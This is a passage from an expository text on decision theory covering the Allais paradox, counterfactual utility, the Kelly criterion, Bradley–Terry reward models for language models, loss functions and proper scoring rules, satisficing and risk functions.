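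Holmes's condition would be impossible if a desire were simply whatever shows up in preference. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this view of desire is an extra claim about psychology, and an implausible one, since beliefs and desires are tied to much besides preference. For example, many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk.

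One can also define utility as the numbers the theorem produces, which removes the gap. But then "maximize expected utility" only means "obey the axioms", and the case for the rule depends on whether the axioms are good. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to defend the rule like a claim in ethics, by weighing its pros and cons and testing it against intuitions about cases. The intuitions that have caused the most trouble concern independence.

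### Allais's choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of choices in which people tend to violate the independence axiom. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, use a version that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested in the 1970s:

| | Riskier option | Safer option | Most people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
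| Choice 1 | $4,000 with probability 0.8 | $3,000 for certain | $3,000 for certain |
| Choice 2 | $4,000 with probability 0.2 | $3,000 with probability 0.25 | $4,000 with probability 0.2 |

Set the utility of getting nothing at 0. In choice 1, most people's preference requires

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

In choice 2, it requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000). Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives

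0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000),

which is the exact opposite. Bernoulli's remedy of bending the utility curve is no help here, because the contradiction arises whatever values u(3,000) and u(4,000) take.

The independence axiom rules out this pattern of choices. Choice 2 is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of facing choice 1 and otherwise getting nothing, which turns the 0.8 chance into 0.2 and the certain option into a 0.25 chance. Both options share the three-in-four chance of getting nothing, so independence requires people to ignore it and choose as they did in choice 1.

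A natural explanation is that getting nothing feels worse after turning down a certain $3,000 than after losing a lottery that was unlikely to pay anyway. If so, the amount of money received does not fully describe the outcome. Koch and colleagues describe the outcome of each option by listing the choice made and what *every* available option would have paid. They call a function that scores these descriptions a counterfactual utility.

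One such function comes from the economist David Bell's theory of regret. It adds 1 − e^(−λr) to the money received, where r is the money received minus what the other option would have paid. The added term never rises above 1 but falls steeply when r is negative, so regret counts far more than rejoicing. With λ = 0.003, and assuming that the two lotteries in each choice are independent, the expected scores in choice 1 are about 2,985 for the certain $3,000 and 1,580 for the 0.8 chance of $4,000. In choice 2 they are about −820 for the 0.2 chance of $4,000 and −23,700 for the 0.25 chance of $3,000. In both choices, most people chose the option with the higher score.

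Independence does not forbid this, because it applies only to mixtures that share an identical third part, and the two options no longer do. In choice 2, the outcome "I took the $3,000 lottery and won nothing, while the other would have paid $4,000" can occur only if one takes the $3,000 lottery.

However, Bell's formula fits both choices only if regret is weighted very heavily. With λ = 0.003, missing $4,000 counts as much as losing about $163,000, and the equivalent loss is at least $10,000 for every value of λ that reproduces both choices. A gentler regret function might do better, but Bell's formula seems more useful as proof that the pattern can be represented than as a measure of how much regret people feel.

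### Scoring what would have happened

Koch and colleagues' main theorem applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to lotteries over *potential outcomes*. Preferences over these lotteries satisfy the axioms exactly when they match the expected values of some counterfactual utility, which is again unique up to a positive linear transformation. The same preferences can break the axioms if we consider only the outcomes that actually result.

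Three lotteries illustrate this for transitivity. Each pays one of three amounts with equal probability:

- a pays 2, 4 or 9
- b pays 1, 6 or 8
- c pays 3, 5 or 7

Suppose a person is offered two of the lotteries a, b and c, and scores 1 if the one she picks pays more than the one she leaves, and 0 otherwise. If the lotteries are independent, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 5/9, so she prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. There is no cycle if the description of each option includes the alternative, because "taking a when b was the alternative" and "taking a when c was the alternative" are then different options.

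This redescription, which earlier reconciled Jack's circular preferences with the axioms, raises the same worry here. Whichever set of descriptions the axioms hold on, a person who trades one pair of lotteries at a time can still trade in a circle and pay for each step. Koch and colleagues show that one can avoid the cycle by fixing the full list of available lotteries in advance and scoring each one against all of them. But then the preference between a and b may depend on what else is on the list, and preferences over the lotteries themselves can still violate independence.

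The dispute began in medicine, where some writers want to express "first do no harm" as a utility function in which killing a patient counts for more than saving one. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that this leads to absurd advice. A player must choose between two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Anyone would take the safer gun. Now apply the asymmetric utility, treating the safer gun as the "treatment" and assuming that the two guns' results are independent:

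- With probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 1/7, the safer gun saves a player whom the other would have killed. This counts for half a point.
- With probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, it kills a player whom the other would have spared. This costs a full point.

The balance is 1/14 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the function ranks the more dangerous gun higher. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that such utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They propose treating each person's result under each option as probabilistic and applying the asymmetric function to the probabilities. The safer gun then ranks higher, because its chance of survival is 6/7 rather than 5/6.

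Koch and colleagues reply that the absurdity comes from the example of the guns, not from the mathematics. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrestee or impose cash bail. Five in six arrestees avoid a new arrest if released, and six in seven if the judge sets bail. If the outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents an arrest for 14% of people but causes one for 12%, and a judge might reasonably give more weight to harm the court itself inflicts. They also object to the remedy, because the asymmetric rule can be written as a formula in more than one way. Two versions that agree whenever each outcome is simply life or death give different values when probabilities are used instead. For the safer gun, one gives +1/2 and the other −1/21.

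The bail case is a fair answer to the charge of absurdity. Release is a natural default and bail an intervention, while neither gun is the default. But the judge's verdict rests heavily on the assumption of independence. Let h be the share of arrestees for whom bail causes an arrest. Bail's overall advantage is 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42, so it must prevent an arrest for a share h + 1/42. Its score relative to release is therefore

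½(h + 1/42) − h = 1/84 − h/2.

This favours bail if h is below 1/42 (about 2.4%) and release if h is above it. The overall arrest rates allow any value of h from 0 to 1/7. Nobody can observe h, because the judge either sets bail for a given person or doesn't. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) notes that, in general, even a perfectly executed randomized trial only puts bounds on such quantities.

Koch and colleagues acknowledge this problem and identify the utilities that avoid it. These are *additive*, meaning that they add up a separate score for what each option would have produced. But with only two options, every additive utility leads to the same decisions as some ordinary utility that ignores what did not happen. So if a counterfactual utility would lead the judge to decisions that no ordinary utility would, the data cannot settle it. With three or more options, additive utilities can lead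 to such decisions.

In a blog post about an earlier version of their paper, also titled *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), Gelman writes that he has never thought regret makes sense as a concept in decision theory. Elsewhere on his blog, in *Survey Statistics*, he accepts that counterfactual utilities can make sense psychologically but not normatively. The theorem can't refute him, because it shows only that preferences about what might have happened can be consistent. Whether they are worth having depends on which differences make it rational to prefer one outcome to another, as in Broome's test.

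### A coin that wins 60% of the time

Even when only money matters, the shape of the utility function can make a large difference once bets are repeated. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets 20 times, at even odds, on a coin that wins 60% of the time. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f.

She maximizes her expected wealth by staking everything on every bet. Staking a fraction f of her wealth multiplies the expectation by 0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f, which is largest at f = 1. After 20 such bets, her expected wealth is 1.2²⁰, or about 38 units. But a single loss leaves her with nothing, so the whole expectation comes from the 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%, chance that she wins all 20 bets and ends up with over a million units.

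To maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth, she should choose f to maximize

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

The slope is zero where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so she can maximize each bet separately, and the answer is the same however many bets remain. The square root of wealth gives an answer in between:

| She maximizes the expected value of | Stake on each bet | Mean wealth after 20 bets | Median wealth after 20 bets |
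|---|---|---|---|
| wealth | 100% | 38.3 | 0 |
| the square root of wealth | 38% | 4.4 | 1.02 |
| the logarithm of wealth | 20% | 2.2 | 1.50 |

All three functions agree that more money is better, and they would rank any list of bank balances in the same order.

The 20% stake is an instance of the Kelly criterion. The engineer John Kelly derived it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), where he tried to give Claude Shannon's rate of transmission a meaning outside coding. He imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy wire and bets on them. He noted that staking everything maximizes expected capital but leaves the gambler "broke with probability one" if he continues indefinitely. By the law of large numbers, the share of winning bets approaches the probability of winning, so in the long run wealth grows at the average logarithmic rate. With probability one, a gambler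 who maximizes that rate will eventually get ahead of anyone who keeps staking a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

Kelly denied that the logarithm had anything to do with the value the gambler places on money. It appears because reinvested winnings multiply, and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler's winnings add up instead of multiplying, so he should maximize his expected winnings each week.

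The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades opposing the idea that this makes the logarithm the right function for everyone with a long horizon. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, Samuelson (1971) attacked the belief that, over a long enough sequence, the Kelly rule comes close to maximizing everyone's expected utility. The square-root gambler is a counterexample. After 20 bets at her own 38% stake, the expected square root of her wealth is 1.48, compared with 1.35 at Kelly's 20%. Every further bet widens the ratio between them, so by her own function she would never do better by switching to Kelly's stake. In a later paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson granted that the probability of a Kelly bettor beating him approaches one as the number of plays grows, but he preferred to act on his own taste for risk.

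These two results are compatible. The Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up ahead of a rival, but in the rare cases where she falls behind, the rival can win so much that those cases outweigh all the others in the rival's average. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

The physicist Ole Peters reopened the dispute in 2011 with *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, in which he argues that Bernoulli had found the right formula for the wrong reason. If a million gamblers each stake everything 20 times, about 37 of them end up with a million units each and the rest with nothing, so the average is 38. But one gambler who makes her bets in sequence doesn't receive that average. Her wealth changes over time at a growth rate, which for bets that multiply wealth is the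 expected logarithm. Peters complains that the arbitrariness of utility "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour". He also notes that Cramer's square root lacks the logarithm's connection with growth over time, and the table supports this, since the square-root gambler's median wealth barely moves in 20 bets.

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) found in an experiment that people's choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility when gains multiplied their wealth and a roughly linear one when gains added to it. Kelly described the same shift in the case of the gambler's wife. The result suggests that a person's attitude to risk is less fixed than Samuelson's argument assumes, but it can't show that people who feel differently are making a mistake.

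The weakness in Peters's position is that nobody can bet for an unlimited time. After 20 bets at the Kelly stake, the gambler still has a 40% chance of having less than she started with. If she stakes 10%, she keeps three quarters of the growth rate and cuts that chance to 24%. The theory of growth doesn't determine which she should prefer. Even people who agree to care about long-run growth can disagree about how to measure it. For the same coin, *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average logarithmic growth by its standard deviation and finds that the best stake by this criterion is zero.

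Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the Kelly rule in practice while accepting that Samuelson was right in theory. He reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 favourable bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake, starting from $1,000. Full Kelly staking multiplied the money more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, while half-sized stakes did so in only one. But its worst run ended with $18, compared with $145 for half-sized stakes.

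Kelly's theorem is a very good reason not to stake everything in a long game, because hardly anyone prefers a one-in-27,000 chance of a million units to a dependable gain. It is a much weaker reason to stake exactly 20%.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Developers of language models face the same question when they train a *reward model*, which gives a numerical score to any answer a language model might produce. People find it hard to assign such scores directly, so annotators compare two answers at a time and the developers infer the scores from these comparisons.

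The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

In the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of winning a comparison. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% probability, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model also assumes one consistent order behind the comparisons. It therefore can't fit circular preferences like those in rock-paper-scissors.

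The sizes of these numbers mean something different from the sizes of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. A Bradley–Terry gap measures how reliably annotators agree. The gap is large if nearly everyone slightly prefers the answer without a spelling mistake, but only 0.4 if 60% of annotators prefer one piece of medical advice to another, even if they all think the difference matters a great deal. Measuring how much better one answer is in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense would require asking annotators to choose between lotteries over answers.

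Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that developers don't need the sizes of a reward model's scores to be right. The model only has to be *order consistent*, meaning that it scores one answer above another whenever the true reward is higher. They prove that, given enough comparisons and some assumptions about annotators' errors, Bradley–Terry scores converge to the true reward up to an additive constant, which they consider more than developers need. They therefore propose a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict from an answer alone whether it won its comparison, and uses the classifier's output as the score.

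Sun and colleagues are right that the order of the scores is enough for best-of-N sampling, a common method in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the same answer on top. Sun and colleagues make the same claim for contextual bandits, problems in which a system sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. Order is enough there too if each action's reward is certain and the system can choose freely in every situation.

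The order of the scores isn't enough when developers compare averages. Suppose one version of a language model always writes answers that score 49, while another writes answers that score 0 half the time and 100 the other half, as in the two lotteries at the start of this section. The second version has the higher average, but if the scores are replaced by their square roots, the first does. Each version is a strategy in this respect, and the order of single answers does not determine the order of strategies.

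The order of the scores is also not enough when training includes a penalty. When developers train a language model to earn high scores, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, so that it doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities of the answers are from the old ones. If a model gives two answers equally often and β = 1, switching to the better answer every time incurs a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69.

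- If the answers score 0 and 1, the switch raises the average score from 0.5 to 1. The gain of 0.5 does not cover the penalty.
- If they score 0 and 2, the gain is 1, and the switch is worth making.

The best policy in each case lies between the extremes. It multiplies the original odds of the better answer by e^(gap/β), so the model should give that answer 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2. Doubling the scores is a positive linear transformation, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows, but it changes the best policy here because the penalty stays the same size. Only adding a constant to every score leaves the best policy unchanged. Bradley–Terry scores can vary only by such a constant, while order-consistent scores in general can vary in other ways too. So a developer who replaces Bradley–Terry scores with the classifier's can expect the same best-of-N results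 if the order is the same, but not the same trained model.

Order is also not enough for deciding whether an answer is good enough to accept. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry scores give no trustworthy threshold for this. The highest-scoring of ten answers may still be bad. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores changes none of the predictions, so a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a score of 3 on another. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers across prompts, mainly because such pairs tend to differ more and are easier to judge, but this would also put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

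The 2026 paper instead has the reward model assign a probability to each of a fixed set of ratings, and uses some examples labelled good, normal or bad to anchor them. The basic method was 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. Adding the labels raised or lowered the overall benchmark score by less than one point at each of four model sizes. A change this small is roughly what one would expect if the benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model ranks the better answer first, since the labels are meant to fix what the ratings mean, not which answer gets the higher one.

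## How a utility or loss function defines the best object

The best object is the best one in the *feasible set*, the set of things available to choose from, so the highest-scoring of ten answers can still be bad. The flat-hunter's formula scores every flat in the city, but she can choose only among the flats on offer.

If X is the feasible set and u is a utility function, the best things are the members of

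argmax u = {x in X : u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in X}.

A utility function's *maximum* is its highest score, and its *argmax* is the set of objects with that score. If flats A, B and C score 700, 700 and 550, the maximum is 700 and the argmax contains A and B. There is a *unique best* object only if the argmax has one member. If other people rent A and B, C becomes the unique best, although its score is still 550. For a loss function, the best objects form the *argmin*, the set of objects with the lowest loss.

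As with best-of-N sampling, the argmax depends only on the order of the scores.

### Best, unbeaten and nearly best

Suppose the flat-hunter no longer has any exchange rate between rent and travel. She counts one flat as at least as good as another only if its rent is no higher and its journey is no longer. Flat D is also on offer:

| | Rent in euros | Journey in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 900 | 40 |
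| Flat D | 1,010 | 30 |
| Flat B | 1,100 | 20 |
| Flat C | 1,200 | 25 |

B beats C on both counts. In every other pair, one flat is cheaper and the other is closer to work, so she can't rank them. Two definitions of "best" now come apart:

- A *greatest* element is at least as good as everything else in the set.
- A *maximal* element is one that nothing else in the set beats.

A, D and B are all maximal, but none of them is greatest. Every greatest element is maximal. In a complete ranking, every maximal element is also greatest, because if y is not better than x, x must be at least as good as y. A finite set always has a maximal element if the ranking is transitive. If we start at any element and keep moving to a better one, we never return to an earlier element, so we must eventually stop at a maximal one.

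The economist Amartya Sen thinks a maximal element is all a reasonable chooser needs. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) imagines a man named Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf may conclude that neither result is at least as good as the other. He can still reject anything worse than both and reasonably choose either. Sen compares him with Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not tell which of two haystacks was better, although either was better than starving.

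This is convincing for a single choice, but a chooser facing a series of choices also needs a rule such as Thornley's policy of never taking an option worse than one already refused.

A maximal element can also fail to be the best choice at any fixed exchange rate. If a minute of travel costs r euros, D beats A only when r is above 11, and it beats B only when r is below 9, so at every rate A or B beats D. But if the flat-hunter minds long journeys disproportionately, and a journey adds the square of its minutes divided by 6 to her loss, D has a loss of 1,160 while A and B have losses of about 1,167. Someone who searches by trying different exchange rates will therefore never find D, even though it may be the flat that suits her best.

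Sometimes coming close to the best is enough. A thing is *near-optimal within ε* if nothing available scores more than ε above it. At the original rate of 10 euros a minute, D scores 690, so A, B and D are all near-optimal within 20 points. Unlike the argmax, near-optimality depends on the differences between scores. A tolerance of 20 makes sense here because each point is worth a euro, but it would be meaningless for a utility function that only ranks things.

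### When nothing is best

Suppose someone may name any whole number and will receive that many euros. No choice is best, because n + 1 always pays more than n. Now suppose that she may name any number below 1 and will receive that fraction of a euro. Again no choice is best, because the number halfway between x and 1 pays more than x. But in the second case she can come as close to the best as she likes. Naming 0.995 leaves her less than a cent short of any other choice, whereas in the first case every number falls short of others by a million euros or more. (A series of choices can create a similar problem, with no good moment to stop.)

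The usual condition that rules out both cases is that u is continuous and X is *compact*. On the number line, a compact set is one that has bounds in both directions and includes its own limit points, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. More generally, from any endless sequence in a compact set one can pick out a subsequence that closes in on some member of the set. A best element then exists, for the following reason:

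1. Choose a sequence of elements whose scores climb towards the lowest ceiling on all the scores, or climb without limit if there is no ceiling.
2. Since X is compact, some subsequence closes in on an element x* of X.
3. Since u is continuous, the scores along this subsequence close in on u(x*). So there is a ceiling after all, and x* reaches it.

In the first example, the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on does not approach any number. In the second, the choices approach 1, which is not in the set. Without continuity, even a compact set may have no best choice, as when she may name any number from 0 to 1 but receives nothing for naming exactly 1. A finite set always has a best element, whatever u is. Compactness and continuity together are sufficient but not necessary, since −x² has its maximum at 0 even when x can be any number.

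### One set of evidence and three best answers

When the thing to choose is an answer to a question, the loss function determines which answer is best, even if everyone agrees about the evidence. Suppose an unknown quantity is equally likely to take any of the five values 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10, so that 0 has a probability of 2/5. *Squared loss* is the square of the difference between the answer and the true value. *Absolute loss* is the difference itself, ignoring its sign. *Zero-one loss* is 0 for an answer that is exactly right and 1 for any other. The expected losses of three answers are:

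| Answer | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each of the three answers is the best possible answer under one of the losses. The answer 3 is best under squared loss but the worst of the three under the other two losses. It can never be exactly right, because 3 is not one of the possible values.

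For squared loss, the expected loss of an answer x is

[2x² + (x − 1)² + (x − 4)² + (x − 10)²] / 5 = x² − 6x + 23.4 = (x − 3)² + 14.4.

This is smallest at x = 3, the mean of the five values. The same algebra works for any set of values, with the mean in place of 3 and the variance in place of 14.4.

Under absolute loss, moving the answer slightly to the right takes it further from every value on its left and closer, by the same amount, to every value on its right. Between 0 and 1, two values are on the left and three on the right, so moving right reduces the expected loss. Between 1 and 4, three are on the left and two on the right, so moving right increases it. The best answer is therefore 1, the median. With an even number of values, every answer between the middle two is equally good, so there can be more than one best answer.

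Zero-one loss counts only the chance of being wrong, so the best answer is the most likely value, or *mode*, which is 0.

Extreme values affect these answers very differently. If the 10 were 100, the mean would rise from 3 to 21, while the median and the mode would not change. The loss can also be greater for errors in one direction than in the other. If an answer that is too low incurs three times as much loss per unit of error as one that is too high, the best answer to the original problem is 4.

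### Forecasters who do not know their loss function

People often ask for a forecast without specifying the loss. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price to show what can go wrong. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the price and always forecast its true mean for the next day. An "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, their average errors were:

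| | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Forecaster who knows the loss | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The statistician comes first among the original three only under squared error. The price was usually low and occasionally very high, so its median was less than half its mean. As a result, the pessimist's tiny forecast did slightly better on absolute error. The optimist did best when the error was divided by the forecast, because dividing by a large forecast makes the error look small. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who also knew the loss function could choose the best forecast for each column, and did at least as well as everyone else in every column.

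Businesses often use the percentage error, which divides the error by the true value instead. In this simulation, true values very close to zero make the expected percentage error infinite for every positive forecast, so it can't identify the best one. A forecast of zero would always have an error of 100%, but the task required a positive number. The informed forecaster named one ten-billionth every day and had an average error of 100%, while the statistician's was about 26 million per cent.

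Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a forecast should either announce the loss function in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a loss that this quantity minimizes. The second option is not always available, because some quantities, such as the variance, are not the best answer under any loss function. Suppose some loss made the variance the only best answer for every distribution. A quantity certain to be 0 and a quantity certain to be 10 both have a variance of 0, so the answer 0 would have the lowest loss in both cases. It would then also have the lowest expected loss for a fair coin toss between 0 and 10, since that expected loss is the average of the two losses. But the coin toss has a variance of 25, so the best answer should have been 25, which contradicts the assumption.

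The variance can be elicited indirectly, by asking for the mean of the quantity and the mean of its square and calculating the variance from them. Zero-one loss elicits the mode when the quantity has a short list of possible values. If the quantity can take any value on a continuous scale, however, every answer is almost certain to be wrong, so all answers have the same expected loss. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, prove that in general no loss function elicits the mode, even by the indirect method that works for the variance.

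### Making honesty the best report

A forecaster may also have to report a probability. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and reports q. Let the true value be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Her expected squared loss is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21,

so her best report is 0.7, which is what she believes. Her expected absolute loss is

0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q,

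which falls steadily as q rises. Reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30. Absolute loss therefore rewards her for claiming a certainty that she does not have. The reason is the same as in the previous example, since the mean of the two possible values is 0.7 and their median is 1.

A loss for reported probabilities is a *proper scoring rule* if an honest report has the lowest expected loss whatever the forecaster believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected loss. Squared loss is strictly proper. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 because he wanted a rule that dishonest forecasters could not exploit. John McCarthy was the first to state the general property clearly, in 1956.

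The *logarithmic rule* is another strictly proper rule. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the rain example, the expected loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The slope is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which again gives q = 0.7. The two rules differ most on extreme mistakes. Someone who reports a probability of 0 for an event that happens has a squared loss of 1 but an infinite logarithmic loss.

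*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. The score depends only on whether the outcome the forecaster rated most likely occurs. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 has the same expected score whether she reports 0.51, 0.7 or 1, so an honest report is optimal, but so are some inaccurate ones.

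Strictly proper rules can be shown on a graph of expected loss against the true probability p. Under squared loss, an honest forecaster's expected loss is p(1 − p), an arch that peaks at p = 0.5. Someone who always reports 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, so her expected loss is 0.49 − 0.4p. This straight line touches the arch at p = 0.7 and lies above it everywhere else. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from technical conditions about infinite scores, every strictly proper rule has this form. Any curve that bends downwards throughout defines such a rule. The tangent at q gives the losses for reporting q, where its height at p = 1 is the loss if the event happens and its height at p = 0 is the loss if it does not.

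All strictly proper rules agree on the best report, but they can disagree about the others. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%, and compare three forecasts:

| Forecast | Expected squared loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.362 |

Both rules rank 10% first, but squared loss ranks 1% above 20% and the logarithmic rule ranks 20% above 1%. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no amount of data removes such disagreements. Since real forecasters are all imperfect, the winner of a tournament may depend on which proper rule it uses, so the organizers have to decide which mistakes matter more. Two forecasting sites use different rules: Good Judgment Open uses squared loss, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule.

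A strictly proper rule can also fail to define a best forecast if the forecasts take an unsuitable form. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge that applied the logarithmic rule to probability densities, which are curves that spread probability over a continuous range. The quantities being forecast could take only certain separate values. A forecaster could improve her score by putting a tall, narrow spike on each of these values, and improve it further by narrowing the spikes. As with the numbers below 1, every forecast had a better one. Allowing only forecasts that assign probabilities directly to the possible values solves the problem.

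### Choosing without taking the maximum

The economist Herbert Simon doubted that people look for the argmax at all. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon's alternative, *satisficing*, relies on an aspiration level, which he defined as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory" (quoted in Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of the paper). A satisficer with threshold t accepts any x for which u(x) ≥ t.

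With a threshold of 600 points, the flat-hunter would accept A, B or D and refuse C. She could take the first satisfactory flat she visits without seeing the others. The near-optimal rule does not allow this, because she would have to know the best score to tell whether a flat came close to it.

Satisficing keeps part of the ranking, since it never accepts one flat and rejects another that scores higher. But it ignores differences between flats on the same side of the threshold, so a flat with 1,500 points is no more acceptable than D with 690. A satisficer can choose in some cases where a maximizer can't. For example, there is no largest number below 1, but many numbers below 1 reach a threshold of 0.9. If nothing on offer reaches the threshold, the satisficer needs a further rule, such as lowering it.

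*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) describes a choice situation as a function from options to results, which may be scores, prices or anything else. A *selection function* takes this whole function as its input and returns the set of acceptable options. Argmax and satisficing are two of many selection functions. For a partial ranking, the paper lets argmax return the maximal elements, so the chooser still has something acceptable when no option is greatest.

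Suppose a restaurant guest always orders the second most expensive wine. He orders the 30-euro wine from a list with wines at 20, 30 and 50 euros. If the restaurant runs out of the 50-euro wine, he orders the 20-euro wine, although the 30-euro wine is still available. No fixed utility function for the three wines can produce both choices by argmax, because the first requires the 30-euro wine to score higher than the 20-euro wine and the second requires the opposite. Under argmax, the best option in a set remains the best when other options disappear. The guest's rule, which uses the full order of the prices, does not have this property.

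Hedges and colleagues also consider someone who wants a result as close as possible to the average. This choice depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. Unlike argmax, it can also depend on how many options lead to each result. Suppose a list has five wines at 10 euros, one at 30 and one at 50. If the guest averages the three different prices, he gets 30 euros and orders the 30-euro wine. If he averages the prices of all seven wines, he gets about 18.60 euros and orders one at 10.

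This generality adds less than it may seem to. In any single situation, giving the options a selection function accepts a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, then taking the argmax, reproduces its choices. A difference appears only when the same scores have to work in several situations. Even then, some of the examples are ordinary maximization, such as the agent who chooses the most profitable legal action unless an illegal one pays more than some threshold. A single utility function reproduces all of this agent's choices if it scores legal actions and above-threshold illegal actions by their profit, and ranks all other illegal actions last.

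Hedges and colleagues accept that one could also redefine the wine drinker's utilities to fit each of his choices, but object that this would misdescribe how he decides. The objection is a good one if the aim is to predict his choices. The rule "second most expensive" predicts what he will order from a list nobody has seen him use, whereas scores fitted to one list may give the wrong prediction for the next.

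Some selection functions do not rank results. In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) describe three judges who choose between two contestants by majority vote. The first judge prefers contestant A. The second and third want only to have voted for the winner. If the first and third judges both vote for A, then A wins however the second judge votes, but he is satisfied only if he votes for A. Two votes with the same result are therefore not equally acceptable to him, which can't happen under argmax. He wants a *fixed point*, a vote identical to the result it leads to. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, had already argued that preferences can depend on the process of choosing.

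A utility function can represent such a judge if the outcome includes his own vote. But whoever writes down the scores then has to work out the result for every combination of votes and check whether the judge was on the winning side. This work has to be repeated if the number of judges changes, whereas the fixed-point rule stays the same.

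## Why a strategy has many scores, and when one strategy dominates another

Choosing the option with the highest score requires a single score for each option, but a strategy has a separate score for each state. Van Rooyen (2025) points out in *On Experiments* that a loss function alone is therefore not enough to determine how to act. Some pairs of strategies can still be ranked without a further principle, because one does at least as well as the other in every state.

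### From losses to risks

Wald's theory has the same parts as the umbrella example. A strategy δ assigns an action δ(x) to each observation x, whose probability P(x | θ) depends on the unknown state θ. The loss from taking action a in state θ is L(θ, a).

The *risk function* R(θ, δ) is the expected loss of the strategy δ, calculated separately for each state:

R(θ, δ) = sum over all x of P(x | θ) × L(θ, δ(x)).

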